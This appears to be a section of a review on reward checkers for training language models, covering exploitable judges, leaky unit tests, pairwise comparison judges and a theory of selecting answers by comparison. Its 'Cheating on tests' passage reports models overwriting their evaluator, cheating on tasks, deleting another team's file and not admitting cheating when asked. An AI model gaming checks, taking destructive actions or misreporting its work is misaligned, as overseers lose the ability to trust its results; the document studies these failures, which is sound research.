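A checker that is more accurate on stored answers can still be worse for training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to judge answers, which made it better at recognising correct ones. The policy then learned to exploit it, and from about step 450 the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts. Some of these checkers accepted empty characters or garbled text. Checkers that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to exploit.

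Unit tests more often pass wrong programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, passed about 15% of the samples that a larger test suite rejected, although only about half of those samples proved wrong on inspection. Such gaps needn't ruin training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that leaky MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems. Unlike planted errors, these gaps come with the test suite and are specific to particular tasks, and the model evidently didn't find a trick that worked across tasks.

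A checker's error rate may change during training, even if it was measured accurately at the start. In one study, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If the same happens during training, a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers at the start could pass a much larger share by the end. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They found no single remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors.

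### Cheating on tests

A model that can run commands may be able to raise its score without solving the task, for example by changing the tests. In one experiment in the survey, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator did so in 99.9% of its attempts by the end of training, and solved 1.2% of the problems. Models can also learn to cheat from examples. Researchers trained six models to imitate solutions, only 1.2% of which involved cheating, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six had begun to cheat.

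Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and that the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

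These rates describe finished models and don't show how often training rewarded cheating. Gray Swan also counts other behaviour besides tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate in one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee honest behaviour in others. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

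Better tests can make a checker harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a project that tightened the graders for a set of agent tasks. This cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents completed as many tasks as before.

### Picking the right answer by comparison

Many questions have a true answer that is hard to check. A proposed fix to a large program either works or doesn't, but the developer may have no tests that cover it. A language model then has to judge, and the strongest argument for comparisons is that it may judge more accurately when it sees two answers together.

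*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example of an error that is easier to see when two solutions are compared. The problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations as different. One solution fixes the position of the 7 and finds 8 arrangements. The other makes the same count, then multiplies by the seven possible positions to get the correct answer, 56. The first solution looks complete when read alone, but the missing factor of seven is hard to overlook when it is read next to the second.

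Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, tested this idea while keeping the scale the same. A model wrote several solutions to each problem and then rated them from 1 to 10, either one at a time or two side by side. In the paired version, a solution's final score was its share of wins, with more weight on wins by a wide margin. The table shows how often the selected solution was right:

| Test and model | Rated alone | Rated in pairs |
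|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, GPT-OSS 20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests, Qwen3 4B | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

The last test used 300 real problems from public software projects. The judge saw only the problem report and the proposed changes, and didn't run any code. Always picking the first solution would have solved 26.3% of the problems. Part of the paired method's advantage may come from extra computation, since it can use up to three comparisons per solution. But when each method used 64 model calls, Qwen3 4B still averaged about 45% on code with pairs and about 33% without.

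Separate ratings failed mainly because too many programs got the same score. On one problem, 12 of 16 programs received 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. The paired judge also gave numerical ratings, so the benefit seems to come from reading two solutions together, and a developer can get it while still using ratings.

The accuracy figures from the 500-pair test in *OpenDeepThink*, 86% for comparisons and 59% for separate verdicts, exaggerate the advantage of comparisons. The 59% counts only the pairs in which the judge accepted the right program and rejected the wrong one. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right programs and rejected 62.2% of the wrong ones, so both programs got the same verdict in about 40% of pairs. If a coin toss decided those pairs, separate verdicts would pick the right program about 79% of the time, making the fairer gap about 7 points instead of 27.

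A gap of that size could still matter over many choices. On the 64 hardest problems, the full system, which also rewrites solutions between rounds of comparison, ended with a correct program for 50%. A rival system that improved each program separately and then took eight yes-or-no votes on each reached 41%. The two systems' candidates were about equally good, with 36% and 33% correct.

Guan and Du's results are less favourable to a simple question about which answer is better. They generated eight solutions per problem and ran a knockout tournament. In their method, five judges decided each match, each looking at one aspect, such as the logic or the units. A second method asked for a yes or no on the same aspects for each solution alone. A third used the tournament but asked five times which solution was better, with no aspect named. These are the percentages of right answers for solutions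 by GPT-5.2:

| Test | Yes or no, by aspect | Comparison, by aspect | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 78.0 | 82.7 | 69.3 |
| HMMT, another mathematics contest | 36.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Legal chess moves | 62.0 | 70.0 | 61.7 |

Comparing by aspect worked best, but plain comparison did worse than yes-or-no verdicts by aspect on all four tests. The order was the same for solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the gains are small, such as 3.2 points on HMMT, which is three problems. Guan and Du didn't test a plain yes-or-no question, so the results don't show which format is better without aspects. But choosing what the judge should look at seems to matter at least as much as showing it two answers.

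Comparison also fails where the judge can't tell right from wrong. On a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, repeated rounds of comparison and rewriting in *OpenDeepThink* raised accuracy in mathematics from 56% to 61%, but lowered it from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, which had only eight questions. Over all 82 questions, accuracy fell by 4 points, while taking the most common answer raised it by 3.

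### Reducing a right-or-wrong reward to comparisons

A theoretical result explains why comparing answers can be easier than marking them. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that doesn't know the rule deciding which answers are right. It sees training prompts with several sampled answers each, marked right or wrong. For a new prompt, it has to pick a right answer from $k$ unmarked ones. The model that writes the answers must have at least a fixed chance $\gamma$ of being right on practically every prompt.

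Their method has three steps:

1. From the marked answers, form pairs, and discard those in which both answers are right or both are wrong.
2. Train a comparator to pick the right answer in the remaining pairs.
3. For a new prompt, compare every answer with every other and return the one with the most wins.

The last step provably works if the comparator is correct whenever it sees one right and one wrong answer. Suppose there are $G$ right answers and $B$ wrong ones. Every right answer beats all $B$ wrong ones, so it has at least $B$ wins. A wrong answer loses to every right one, so it can beat at most the other $B-1$ wrong ones. With two right answers out of eight, each right one has at least six wins and each wrong one has at most five. The comparator's choices between two right or two wrong answers don't change this result, so it doesn't have to learn how to judge those pairs.

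Marking each answer right or wrong can be much harder than picking one right answer. In one of the paper's examples, every prompt has two possible answers. The first is always right. The second is right on some prompts and wrong on others, without any pattern, so no amount of training can show whether it is right on a new prompt. The learner can still always pick a right answer. It returns the first answer if that is among the samples and the second otherwise. The second must then be right, because the samples are assumed to include a right answer.

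Hanneke and colleagues also prove that the learner can succeed with enough data if and only if there is a limit to the size of "shattered" sets of pairs. A set is shattered if the possible rules allow every combination of winners, so that knowing some winners doesn't help predict the rest. In the example, the first answer never loses to the second, so no pair can go either way and the learner needs no training data.

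To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% across prompts when $\gamma$ is 5%, the theorem requires 60 samples. These form 1,770 pairs, and to keep the chance of any harmful mistake low, the comparator can misjudge only about one random pair in 35,000. An accuracy of 86% falls far short of this, although the bound is worst-case and tournaments can work with far weaker judges than it requires.

The theorem supports learning to compare answers, but the labels for those comparisons still come from marks on single answers. It gives no reason to collect people's preferences when a checker can supply those marks. It also covers only the choice among samples, so if all of them are wrong, the tournament still selects a wrong answer.

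The paper shows that a 1-or-0 reward learned from single answers can fail where comparisons succeed, but it leaves open whether a learned reward with more values could work. In the example, a score that always ranks the first answer above the second would be enough.

### Partial progress and matters of degree

If every sample fails, a 1-or-0 reward gives GRPO no training signal, but a judge may still see that one attempt is closer to correct than another. *OpenDeepThink* instructs its judge to choose the program that needs fewer changes to pass if both seem wrong. The judge also explains each choice in a sentence per program, and the model uses those comments to rewrite its solutions.

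In one round of rewriting, the model repaired 24.2% of 306 wrong programs with such comments and 15.7% without any. The advantage was about 26 points on problems of medium difficulty but only about 4 on hard ones. In the runs with two weaker models, 17 problems had no correct solution at the start, and the success rate on each of them stayed at or below 5% in every later round. So ranking partial progress helped mostly when the model could already solve the problem some of the time, which is also when a 1-or-0 reward begins to work.

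The experiment didn't update the model's parameters. Yao and colleagues did when they trained on pairs of wrong answers, so training on such rankings might achieve more. But "closer" can be misleading. A program with the right method may fail every test because of a typo, while one with the wrong method may pass nearly all of them but need more than a small change to pass the last.

Singh and colleagues faced another risk when they trained one model both to write programs and to judge pairs of them. Unit tests determined which programs were correct, and the model earned a reward for judging correctly. If training included pairs of two incorrect programs, the model could learn to write empty programs because they are easy to judge. The researchers therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program. The resulting model selected the correct program 6.5 to 7.3 percentage points more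 often than a model trained to judge programs one at a time.

Sometimes the wanted behaviour hardly ever appears in the samples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, kalomaze argues that a reward model trained on comparisons can then move a policy gradually towards that behaviour, because it still scores some answers higher than others. The blog post describes an experiment with Qwen3 8B, which usually gave made-up details when asked about researchers who didn't exist. A hidden instruction was used to produce answers saying that the name was unfamiliar. These answers were labelled as preferred for invented people and rejected for real people.

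In the first version, the policy was rewarded for ever higher scores and began to deny knowing real people as well. kalomaze corrected this by balancing the two kinds of question and rewarding the policy for matching the range of scores the preferred answers received, rather than for the highest possible score. The final model admitted ignorance more often and still answered questions about real people. But the original model, though it usually invented details, already gave the wanted answer some of the time. kalomaze also didn't compare the method with simply fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which already contained the wanted behaviour.

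Comparisons have a more lasting use when the property has degrees. A chess move is either legal or illegal, but legal moves range from blunders to the best available, and a yes-or-no verdict has to set a cutoff within that range. Guan and Du asked models for White's 14th move in positions from grandmaster games and had the chess program Stockfish evaluate the results, in units of one pawn. For Qwen3 8B, the average evaluation rose from 0.68 with yes-or-no verdicts by aspect to 1.22 with comparisons by aspect. For GPT-5.2, it rose only from 1.86 to 1.98.

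A developer with access to Stockfish wouldn't need either kind of judge, because the program can score each chess move directly. Comparisons are more useful for properties that vary by degree but that no program can score directly, such as how clearly a correct proof is written.
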